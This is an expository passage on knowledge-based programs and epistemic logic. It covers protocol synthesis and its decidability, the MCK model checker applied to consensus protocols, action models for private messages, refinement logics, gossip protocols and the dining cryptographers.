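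The same program with the knowledge test also works on other lines if the designer changes the ordinary test that implements the knowledge test. For example, if every message arrives after exactly five rounds, a sender that waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times. With the knowledge test, it sends the bit only five times, because after five rounds it knows that the first copy has arrived.

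### Programs with no implementation and programs with several

On a line that always delivers, even five copies are wasteful, since one is enough. It seems that S could stop as soon as it knows that R *will* receive the bit:

if K_S ◇(R has received the bit), do nothing; otherwise send the bit.

No protocol implements this program. If S ever sends the bit, R will receive it, and S knows this in advance because it knows its own protocol, so under the test S should not send the bit. But if S never sends the bit, R will never receive it, and S knows that too, so S should send it. Halpern and Moses report that this program was in a draft of the textbook for several months before the four authors noticed the problem.

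The difficulty is that an agent's actions depend on the results of her knowledge tests, which depend on the set of all possible runs, which in turn depends on what the agents do. The usual solution is to start from a candidate protocol without knowledge tests, generate its runs, and evaluate the program's knowledge tests in them. The candidate implements the program if these tests prescribe the same actions as the candidate. This definition does not guarantee that an implementation exists, or that there is only one.

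Van der Meyden's *Knowledge-Based Programs* gives an example with two implementations. A robot starts at position 0, and in each round the environment either moves it one position forward or leaves it in place. Its sensor may be wrong by one in either direction, and its local state is just the current reading. It runs the program "if you know that you are at position 2, 3 or 4, halt".

One implementation halts when the reading is 3. A reading of 3 can occur only at positions 2, 3 and 4, so the robot knows it is in the goal. At a reading of 4, the robot might already be at position 5, because the sensor may have skipped 3 on the way. The robot therefore knows it is in the goal if and only if the reading is 3, as the program requires.

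The other implementation halts when the reading is 3, 4 or 5. At position 4 the sensor must show one of these numbers, so the robot never reaches position 5. A reading of 4 or 5 therefore also guarantees that the robot is in the goal. This protocol is consistent too, and it is better because the first one may let the robot pass the goal without ever halting. Even when a protocol implements the program, a designer still has to check that it does what she wants.

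If the tests contain no temporal operators, the agents always know the time, and every partial run can be continued, then the program has exactly one implementation, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. What agents know at moment 5, for example, then depends only on what could have happened up to that moment, which their earlier actions determine, so we can settle the tests one moment at a time. The sender's program doesn't meet these conditions because its tests contain temporal operators. The robot has no clock, so what it knows when it reads 4 depends on whether it could have the same reading much later.

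For programs like the sender's, Halpern and Moses propose testing whether R would receive the bit even if S did not send it now. This "if" is counterfactual and refers to the most similar runs in which S sends nothing. With an ordinary logical "if", "if I do not send, R will receive it" would be automatically true whenever S sends the bit, so S should not have sent it. Some of the counterfactual runs violate the protocol, so the designer has to add them and mark them as less likely. S then only believes, rather than knows, that it will follow its protocol. With this test, S sends the bit once on the five-round line.

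### Acting on the absence of knowledge

In the bit-transmission program, S sends the bit when it does not know something. Other agents would find this hard to verify, but S tests only its own ignorance, and it always knows what it does not know.

Such tests mainly save messages. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* describes a program for spreading a value from process 1 through a network. Each process that knows the value stores it and sends it to each neighbour, unless it knows that the neighbour already knows it. The test for knowledge ensures that no process stores a wrong value, and the test for its absence determines which neighbours receive a message.

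Suppose three processes form a line, with process 2 in the middle. Normally process 2 receives the value from process 1 and forwards it to process 3. But if all three processes know from the start that process 3 already has the same value as process 1, process 2 forwards nothing.

Giving agents more information at the start can therefore break a property such as "process 2 eventually sends a message to process 3". Sanders objected that ordinary programs never lose such guarantees when the designer restricts the initial conditions. Halpern replied that nobody should want to preserve an unnecessary message. This is convincing for the network, but in his other example, the muddy children, the extra information causes a real loss. If the father says "child 1 is muddy" instead of "at least one of you is muddy", the other muddy children never find out that they are muddy, because they can no longer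 learn anything from child 1's answers. A designer who gives the agents extra information has to recheck her program.

Absence of knowledge also enters through the word "whenever". Compare two rules about acknowledgements:

- Acknowledge *only if* you know that the message has arrived: □(¬ack ∨ K received).
- Acknowledge *whenever* you know that it has arrived: □(¬K received ∨ ack).

Only the second formula has a negation before K. It rules out waiting, because an agent who has not acknowledged must not yet know. A knowledge-based program imposes both formulas, since it prescribes an action exactly when the test is true. Van der Meyden and Vardi prove that implementing such a program with perfect recall amounts to realising a specification of this if-and-only-if form. So a designer who wants agents to act as early as possible generally needs a specification that is not positive, even if none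 of the messages is about ignorance.

### Finding a protocol for a temporal specification

A specification may be satisfiable even though no protocol realises it. It may hold only in runs where the environment happens to cooperate, whereas a protocol has to work whatever the environment does.

For a single agent with perfect recall in a finite environment, van der Meyden and Vardi give an algorithm that decides whether a protocol satisfying the specification exists and constructs one if it does. The algorithm uses the infinite tree of all sequences of observations the agent might make. A labelling of this tree gives, for each sequence, the agent's action, the environment states she considers possible, and which parts of the specification are true there. The algorithm builds a tree automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the labellings that are consistent and satisfy the specification.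 If the automaton accepts any labelling, it accepts one that comes from a protocol with finitely many states.

The algorithm's running time is exponential in the size of the environment and doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Synthesis from temporal specifications without knowledge is already this hard in the worst case, even if the agent observes everything, so adding knowledge does not raise the worst-case complexity.

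The resulting protocol may not store the knowledge that the specification mentions. The protocol "always flip the switch", for example, needs only one internal state, which does not record whether the switch is on. The agent knows the position only in the sense that it follows from a complete log of her observations. This is not enough if the agent must report what she knows, as a nuclear reactor controller may have to do by telling an operator when radiation becomes critical. The designer can then give the agent extra actions for saying what she knows, and require her to say exactly that. A protocol that meets this requirement has to keep track of the relevant facts.

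Synthesis is undecidable in general with two or more agents. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990 for two agents with incomplete information, even when the specification does not mention knowledge. Van der Meyden and Vardi conjectured that synthesis would be decidable in two special kinds of environment. *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Wilke, 2005) proves one half of the conjecture and refutes the other.

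Synthesis is decidable for all specifications, including ones with ignorance conditions, in broadcast environments, where agents have private information but can communicate only by messages that reach everyone at once. An example is a group of card players who make public announcements from a fixed finite list. The proof treats the whole group as one agent. Protocols are deterministic and only an agent's own actions change her private state, so her starting information and the public messages determine everything she knows later. If agents can receive new private inputs, this no longer holds and the problem becomes undecidable again.

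The conjecture fails for hierarchical environments, where the agents form a sequence in which each observes at least as much as the next. Synthesis is undecidable even for two agents, one that sees everything and one that sees nothing. At any moment, the blind agent knows only what is true in all runs. The proof represents the value of a counter as the number of different histories that have led to a certain state. The specification can test whether the counter is zero by checking whether the blind agent considers that state possible. The agents' protocols can therefore simulate a machine whose behaviour no program can predict.

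| Environment | No knowledge in the specification | Positive specification | Any specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| broadcast | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| hierarchical | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| several agents, no restriction | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

### What positivity contributes

In specifications over time, positive formulas may also contain temporal operators such as "next", "always" and "until", still with no negation before K. Van der Meyden and Wilke prove that a program can convert any positive specification φ and environment E into a specification φ′ without knowledge operators and an environment E′, such that some protocol realises φ in E if and only if some protocol realises φ′ in E′. If E is hierarchical, so is E′. They also prove that synthesis without knowledge operators is decidable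 in hierarchical environments, so this reduction makes synthesis from positive specifications decidable there too.

In E′, each agent acts and also declares which of the specification's knowledge formulas are true of her. The new specification replaces "Anne knows ψ" with "Anne declares that she knows ψ", and requires ψ to be true whenever she declares this.

Anne's declaration depends only on her observations, so if she makes it in one run, she makes it in every run she cannot tell apart from that one. The added condition ensures that ψ is true in all these runs, which is what it means for her to know ψ, so no one has to inspect her knowledge directly.

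Anne may also know things that she doesn't declare. This is harmless in a positive specification, which never requires her not to know something. But if the specification contained "Anne does not know ψ", she could appear to satisfy it by saying nothing, even if she knew ψ.

In the announcement logics, positivity helps because true positive formulas stay true. Over time, facts can change, so true positive formulas may become false. Positivity still helps here because we can check a claim to knowledge separately in each run.

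The theorem applies to secrecy. Suppose High sees everything that Low sees and also knows a secret p. The designer wants to know whether High and Low could agree on a protocol that leaks p through some unintended channel. She is therefore asking whether ◇(K_L p ∨ K_L ¬p), "Low eventually knows whether p", is realisable. She wants Low to remain ignorant, but the formula is positive because it describes the leak she hopes is impossible. If the formula is unrealisable, no protocol leaks the secret in every run, but a protocol that leaks it in some runs may still exist.

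### Filling in the tests one moment at a time

A designer who has already written a knowledge-based program needs a tool that replaces its knowledge tests. Huang and van der Meyden added one to the model checker MCK. It handles programs that always end and whose tests contain no temporal operators, and it assumes that agents know the time. These are conditions under which exactly one implementation exists. The tool works as follows:

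1. It starts with the set of all possible initial states.
2. For each knowledge test due at the current moment, it works out for which of the agent's observations the test is true. It then writes this as a condition on the variables she can observe.
3. It puts these conditions into the program, runs one step from every state in the set, and repeats step 2 with the states that result.

A father tells two children that at least one of them is muddy. There are three possible states, and each child sees only the other. The program tells each child to say "yes" if she knows whether she is muddy, and "no" otherwise. In the first round, she knows exactly when the other child is clean, so that becomes the condition for saying "yes". If one child is clean, the muddy one says "yes" and the clean one says "no". If both are muddy, both say "no". Either way, both children then know whether they are muddy,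 so the condition in the second round is "true".

The tool represents the sets of states as binary decision diagrams. For agents with perfect recall, it adds variables that store their earlier observations, then treats these agents as if they knew only their current observation and the time.

### Faster decisions in consensus protocols

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) applies MCK to Byzantine agreement. Each of n agents starts with a preferred value, and up to t of them may be faulty. All nonfaulty agents must decide on the same value, which some agent must have preferred at the start. In the simultaneous version they must decide in the same round, while in the eventual version they may decide at different times.

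The study uses two failure models. In the crash model, a faulty agent sends only some of its messages in the round when it crashes, and none afterwards. In the sending-omissions model, a faulty agent may omit any message at any time but still receives everything others send it.

In the simultaneous version, an agent following the knowledge-based program waits until the nonfaulty agents have common knowledge that some agent started with a certain value, then decides on that value, or on the lowest if several qualify. Since an agent may not know whether it is faulty, it checks whether it knows that, if it is nonfaulty, this common knowledge exists. The designer fixes in advance which messages the agents send and what they remember. MCK then looks for the earliest time at which they can decide, so it synthesises the decision rule but not the messages.

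In a standard protocol called FloodSet, every agent repeatedly sends all the values it has seen. The textbook rule is to decide after t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of agents that may crash. Model checking with MCK showed that this is sometimes later than necessary. For example, three agents of whom two may crash can decide after two rounds instead of three. In general, if there are n agents and t is at least n − 1, they can decide after n − 1 rounds.

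The rule holds because all remaining agents have the same values after a round without a crash. If none of the first n − 1 rounds is free of crashes, only one agent is left, so disagreement is impossible. Alpturer and colleagues later proved the rule for all n and t. They note that a construction from 1990 already yields a protocol that stops this early.

They also let each agent record how many messages it received in the latest round, including one from itself. This allows an even earlier decision in one case. An agent that hears only from itself knows that all the others have crashed and can decide at once. Remembering the previous round's count as well brought no further gain for simultaneous decisions in the crash model, although it is known to help in the eventual version.

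In the eventual version with the values 0 and 1, an agent decides 0 if it prefers 0 or knows that another agent has just decided 0. It decides 1 if it knows that no agent is deciding 0. In the jury example, it was hard to verify that something was not happening, but here agents can establish this because they work in rounds and at most t of them are faulty. In the simplest version, agents send a message only when they decide, and an agent that has heard of no 0 by time t + 1 can safely decide 1, provided the assumed limit on failures holds.

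The table gives some of the running times for the simultaneous version. The experiments ran on one core of a desktop computer, with a ten-minute limit.

| What agents record | Agents | Possible faults | Checking a rule | Synthesising a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values seen | 3 | 2 | 0.2 seconds | 1 second |
| values seen | 4 | 4 | 3 seconds | 5 min 40 s |
| values seen | 5 | 2 | 35 seconds | 2 min 42 s |
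| values seen | 5 | 5 | 1 min 12 s | over the limit |
| values seen | 6 | 1 | 1 min 13 s | over the limit |
| values and message count | 4 | 2 | 23 seconds | 2 min 1 s |
| values and message count | 5 | 1 | over the limit | over the limit |

With six agents and two possible faults, even checking the rule for FloodSet exceeded the limit. Synthesis for the eventual version succeeded with at most three agents, or at most two if they also exchanged their initial preferences. More time would not have helped much, since many of the unfinished computations had run for up to two days in earlier tests without finishing.

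Alpturer and colleagues attribute the rapid growth partly to the n(n − 1) messages per round, since binary decision diagrams tend to handle only 100 to 200 variables. Another method in MCK checked the purely temporal requirements of a more complex protocol, with five agents and four possible faults, in about two minutes. This method cannot handle the test for common knowledge, so it can confirm that a protocol is correct but not that it decides as early as possible.

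They therefore recommend synthesising a rule for a few agents, guessing the general pattern, and testing the guess on slightly larger cases with model checking, which is faster. A proof for any number of agents still has to be done by hand.

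## What changes when messages are private?

Unlike a public announcement, a private message can increase the number of states, as the secret tip to Anne did in the jury example. To search for private messages, a designer has to represent both what the message says and what each agent notices about the communication.

### Events that others may not notice

An action model has the same structure as an epistemic model, with events instead of states. It consists of:

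- a finite set of events that may have taken place;
- for each agent, a relation that links the events she cannot tell apart;
- for each event, a precondition, which is a formula that must be true for the event to occur.

Galimullin and Kuijer (2023), in *Quantification in Dynamic Epistemic Logic Day 5*, describe the idea as making several announcements at once without telling anyone which one it really was.

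The product update M ⊗ E combines an epistemic model M with an action model E, and shows what the agents know afterwards:

- Its states are the pairs (s, e) such that the precondition of e is true in s.
- An agent cannot tell (s, e) from (t, f) if she could not tell s from t and cannot tell e from f.
- The facts in (s, e) are the same as in s.

In the jury example, M has two states, "won" and "lost", which Bill can tell apart and Anne cannot. E has two events. "Tip" has the precondition p, since the juror tells Anne that she has won, and "no tip" can occur in any state. Anne can tell the events apart and Bill cannot. Of the four possible pairs, three remain:

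| | tip | no tip |
|---|---|---|
| **won** | (won, tip) | (won, no tip) |
| **lost** | excluded, since p is false | (lost, no tip) |

Bill cannot tell the two "won" states apart, because he does not know whether there was a tip. Anne cannot tell the two "no tip" states apart, because without a tip she does not know whether she has won. We have now calculated the three-state model from before. A public announcement is an action model with a single event.

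The calculation assumes that the agents agree on which events were possible. Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017), in *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, criticise action models because the model is in effect common knowledge among the agents. Here everybody knows that Bill suspects a tip to Anne and nothing else. Real suspicions are less clearly defined, as in the example of an e-mail with blind-copied recipients in Sietsma's *Logics of Communication and Knowledge* (2012). The other recipients cannot see these names, but if they think about it, they realise that somebody may have received a blind copy. A designer who leaves out one of these possibilities may wrongly conclude that an agent knows something, especially that somebody else is ignorant of a fact.

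### Building the event from the goal

In arbitrary action model logic, which James Hales developed in 2013, a designer can ask whether any informative event, public or private, achieves a goal:

The formula ⟨⊗⟩φ is true in state s of M if and only if some action model E with quantifier-free preconditions has an event e such that the precondition of e is true in s and φ is true in (s, e) of M ⊗ E.

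French, Hales and Tay (2014), in *A composable language for action models*, give an example in which Ed, James and Tim are waiting to hear about a grant application. The goal is that:

- Ed knows that the application succeeded;
- James does not know the result, but knows that Ed or Tim does;
- Tim does not know the result either, but knows that if the application failed, James knows that it did.

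If all three start with the same information, no public announcement can achieve this, because they still have the same information afterwards. Three private messages can achieve it: Ed receives congratulations, James reads that at least one applicant for each grant has heard the result, and Tim reads that the first investigator of every unsuccessful application has been notified.

French and colleagues also show how to compute such an event from any goal φ. The event makes φ true whenever it occurs, and it can occur whenever some event could make φ true. The construction first rewrites φ as a disjunction of cases. Each case states some facts and lists, for each agent, the formulas she should consider possible. She should also know that one of them is true. The construction then builds an event for each listed formula, which has fewer layers of knowledge than φ, and combines these events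 so that each agent cannot tell which of the events on her own list took place. If the goal is about knowledge, the construction must also ensure that each agent considers the actual event possible.

If the goal is that Anne knows q but Bill does not know that she does, Anne's list contains only q. Bill's list contains "Anne knows q" and "Anne does not know q". The event for the first formula in Bill's list is telling Anne q, and the event for the second is telling her nothing. The combined event tells Anne q and leaves Bill not knowing whether anyone told her.

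The constructed event may have to depend on the state. For the goal "Anne knows whether p", no single public announcement works in every state, so the event includes two alternatives. Anne is told p if p is true and ¬p if p is false.

We can also represent a private message by stating which links between states to keep. If Anne opens an envelope containing the truth about p while Bill watches, we keep all of Bill's links, but only those of Anne's that join states with the same value of p. *Arrow Update Synthesis* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2018) shows how to construct such updates from the goal, for arbitrary relations between states.

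Neither method specifies who sends the messages. Van Ditmarsch suggests a version for named senders, in which each sender must know that what she says is true and must say the same thing in all events she cannot tell apart. In his example, Anne and Bill each know a different secret code. Anne wants Cath to know hers and Bill wants Dave to know his, and nobody else should learn either code. Anne tells Cath and Bill tells Dave in private, while all four know that both conversations are taking place. As of 2020, nobody had axiomatised this version.

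### Why more kinds of message can make the problem easier

Although APAL is undecidable, arbitrary action model logic is decidable. This is surprising, since its quantifier covers every public announcement and many other events. The reason is that we can eliminate ⟨⊗⟩ from every formula. For the goal that Anne knows q and Bill does not know that she does, the result is short:

⟨⊗⟩(K_a q ∧ ¬K_b K_a q) is equivalent to q ∧ ¬K_b K_a q.

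If some event achieves the goal, q must already be true, because the facts do not change. Bill also cannot already know that Anne knows q, because K_b K_a q is positive and would have remained true. Conversely, suppose that q is true and Bill considers it possible that Anne does not know q. If we tell Anne q so that Bill cannot rule out that nothing happened, he still considers it possible that she does not know q.

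We cannot eliminate APAL's quantifier from the same goal, because whether a public announcement achieves it can depend on a fact that the formula doesn't mention, such as the one in Anne's diary. A private message does not need such a fact, because the new states already differ in whether Anne received the message.

The general method comes from refinement modal logic, whose quantifier means "there is a refinement after which". Van Ditmarsch reports that this quantifier and ⟨⊗⟩ are interchangeable in every formula. For arbitrary relations between states, the main step is for goals in which each agent considers every formula on her list possible and knows that one of them is true. Some refinement achieves such a goal if and only if, for each formula on an agent's list, she already considers possible a state that has a refinement in which the formula is true.

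One direction follows from the "back" condition. For the other, van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*, place all these separate refinements side by side and add a new copy of the actual state. For each agent, they link the copy to exactly the states that her list requires. A question about a complicated goal thus becomes several questions about simpler ones. After enough steps, only facts remain, which communication does not change.

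This construction does not work with public announcements, because they cannot give each agent a separate copy of a state. If we delete a state so that Anne learns something, we also delete it for Bill.

This step is not correct for knowledge. Suppose Anne does not know p. We could let her know p by telling her, or leave her not knowing it by telling her nothing, but we cannot make her consider both outcomes possible, because she always knows whether she knows p. Bozzelli and colleagues mention a separate axiomatisation for knowledge, and van Ditmarsch explains that it also eliminates the quantifier, leaving ordinary formulas of S5. Both logics are therefore decidable for knowledge too.

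Refinement modal logic is decidable, but van Ditmarsch reports a conjecture that, with several agents, no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time needed to decide it. When the starting model is given, the problem can be harder than it is with public announcements. Checking whether a single public announcement achieves a quantifier-free goal is NP-complete, whereas *Closing a Gap in the Complexity of Refinement Modal Logic* (2013) proves that model checking with one refinement quantifier is PSPACE-hard.

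The extreme case in which no agent knows any fact, and this is common knowledge, suggests why. Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues prove that every model is a refinement of the model of this situation. So any goal consistent with the actual facts can be achieved by giving agents information, and checking whether a goal is achievable amounts to checking whether it is satisfiable.

### When the designer has a fixed stock of actions

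In practice a designer may have only a few kinds of message available. An epistemic planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and a finite set of actions, usually represented by action models. A plan is a finite sequence of these actions, with repetitions allowed, that achieves the goal. Van Ditmarsch reports that it is often undecidable whether a plan exists, and attributes this to the repetition.

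If every event is available, any sequence of events has the same effect as some single event, so the designer never needs a second step. If only a fixed set of events is available, that single event may not be in the set. Each action can also add states, as the tip to Anne did, so there may be no limit on how long a program has to search.

The search is guaranteed to end if the actions can lead to only finitely many relevantly different situations. For a finite initial model, this covers several cases:

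- **All actions are public announcements.** The model never grows, and a model with n states has only finitely many subsets.
- **There is only one agent, and the actions are about knowledge in the sense of S5.** After merging duplicates, her situation consists of the actual facts and the combinations of facts she considers possible. With finitely many facts, there are finitely many such situations.
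- **The preconditions mention only facts.** If the goal has d layers of knowledge, we need to describe each situation only to depth d. The description before an action determines the description afterwards, and there are finitely many descriptions, though the number can be enormous.

The argument for the third case fails if a precondition involves knowledge, because predicting the first d layers after the action may then require deeper layers from before it. Each repetition of the action can increase the depth needed.

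Planning often involves changing facts as well as knowledge, for example by putting one block on top of another. Whether a goal is achievable is then an interesting question only if the designer can use only a fixed set of events. Van Ditmarsch points out that a designer who could use every event that changes facts and knowledge could achieve any consistent goal in any situation.

### Gossip by telephone

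Gossip protocols are a practical case with only one kind of action. Each agent has a secret, and when two agents call each other, they exchange all the secrets they hold. The usual goal is for everyone to know every secret. For four agents a, b, c and d with secrets A, B, C and D, four calls are enough:

| After the call | a knows | b knows | c knows | d knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D |
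| ab | AB | AB | C | D |
| cd | AB | AB | CD | CD |
| ac | ABCD | AB | ABCD | CD |
| bd | ABCD | ABCD | ABCD | ABCD |

For n ≥ 4 agents, the minimum is 2n − 4 calls, as *Knowledge and Gossip* (Attamah, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2014) recounts. One of the four central agents first calls each agent outside the group, the four then make the calls in the table, and the same agent calls each outsider again. For six agents this takes eight calls.

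The agents must agree on this schedule in advance. If they can't, each agent can decide on its own whom to call, choosing anyone whose secret it doesn't know. Once two agents have spoken, each knows the other's secret, so no pair speaks twice. Because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the calls must end, and they end only when every agent knows every secret. In the worst case every pair speaks, which takes 15 calls for six agents.

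The content of each call is positive, since the callers exchange only facts. The caller's own ignorance triggers the call, and she can check it against her list of secrets, so nobody else has to verify it. However, *Dynamic Gossip* (2015) identifies two tasks that the agents do not carry out by themselves, which are choosing who calls next and checking whether all agents know all secrets. An agent with a complete list knows that she has nobody left to call, but she may not know whether the others have finished.

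Whether she knows this depends on how private the calls are. Attamah and colleagues distinguish three versions, in which the other agents see who is calling whom, notice only that some call is taking place, or don't notice the call at all. Each agent learns the same secrets in all three versions, but what she knows about the other agents differs. If everyone sees who is calling whom, it remains common knowledge who knows which secrets, so after the four calls in the table, all four agents know that everyone knows every secret.

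This stronger goal is harder to reach if calls can go unnoticed. *Everyone Knows that Everyone Knows* (2020) defines an expert as an agent who knows all secrets, and a super expert as one who knows that everyone is an expert. Everyone becomes a super expert if each pair has a call after which both are experts. To achieve this among n agents, agent a first calls all but one of the others, which takes n − 2 calls. Then every pair speaks once, starting with a and the agent she skipped, then a and each of the others, and then the remaining pairs. The total is n − 2 + n(n − 1)/2, or eight calls for four agents and 19 for six.

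This is an upper bound. A lower bound is harder to prove, because agents can sometimes infer that somebody is an expert without speaking to them. With three agents, suppose a calls b, then b calls c, then a calls b again and hears C. Since b did not have C before, he must have got it from c, and in that call c received A and B. So a knows that c is an expert.

In the 2020 paper, super experts neither make nor answer calls, and all agents know the protocol. In the schedule above, a becomes a super expert after 2n − 3 calls. Each of the others can then learn that everyone is an expert by calling her and getting no answer. For six agents, this takes nine calls and five unanswered attempts, instead of 19 calls. But the inference is safe only if calls never go unanswered for any other reason, which is again an assumption about something that did not happen.

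### The dining cryptographers

Unlike gossip protocols, the dining cryptographers protocol must keep some participants from learning something. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) quotes David Chaum's story about three cryptographers at a restaurant. Either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has already paid for their dinner. They want to know whether the NSA paid, but if one of them did, the other two should not find out who.

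Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then says whether the two coins they see are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. If nobody paid, the number of "different" statements is even, because going once round the three coins ends at the starting coin, so the face must change an even number of times. A payer reverses one statement, which makes the number odd.

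Call the cryptographers Dora, Emil and Finn, and suppose Dora did not pay. The coin she shares with Emil shows heads, and the one she shares with Finn shows tails. All three say "different", so she knows that Emil or Finn paid. Which of them it was depends on the coin she cannot see:

| Coin between Emil and Finn | Emil sees | Finn sees | Who said the opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads, heads | heads, tails | Emil |
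| tails | heads, tails | tails, tails | Finn |

If the coin is fair and Dora had no reason to suspect one of them more, she still has none after the protocol, so she can neither know who paid nor guess better than chance.

Each cryptographer announces a single bit that he or she knows, so the messages are formally positive. Yet the others cannot verify them, because comparing the statements with the coins would reveal the payer. They have to trust that everybody follows the rules and assume that at most one of them paid. If two did, the number of "different" statements would be even and the third cryptographer would wrongly conclude that the NSA had paid.

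Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden drop the assumption of a single payer in a version for sending anonymous messages. The participants repeat the protocol, and a sender reverses their statement whenever the next bit of the message is 1. Two senders can interfere with each other, so the program tests whether an agent knows there is a conflict. To replace this test with an ordinary one, the designer guesses a condition, the model checker MCK returns a counterexample if the guess is wrong, and the designer corrects it. Using this method, the two researchers found unexpected situations in which agents can detect a conflict, and others in which the protocol ends but a sender cannot be sure the message got through.

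The ignorance goal also depends on the participants sharing nothing else. If Finn tells Dora how the coin between him and Emil landed, she knows who paid. He can tell her years later, as long as she remembers her own coins and the three statements everybody heard, and nobody who watched the dinner can rule out that he has.
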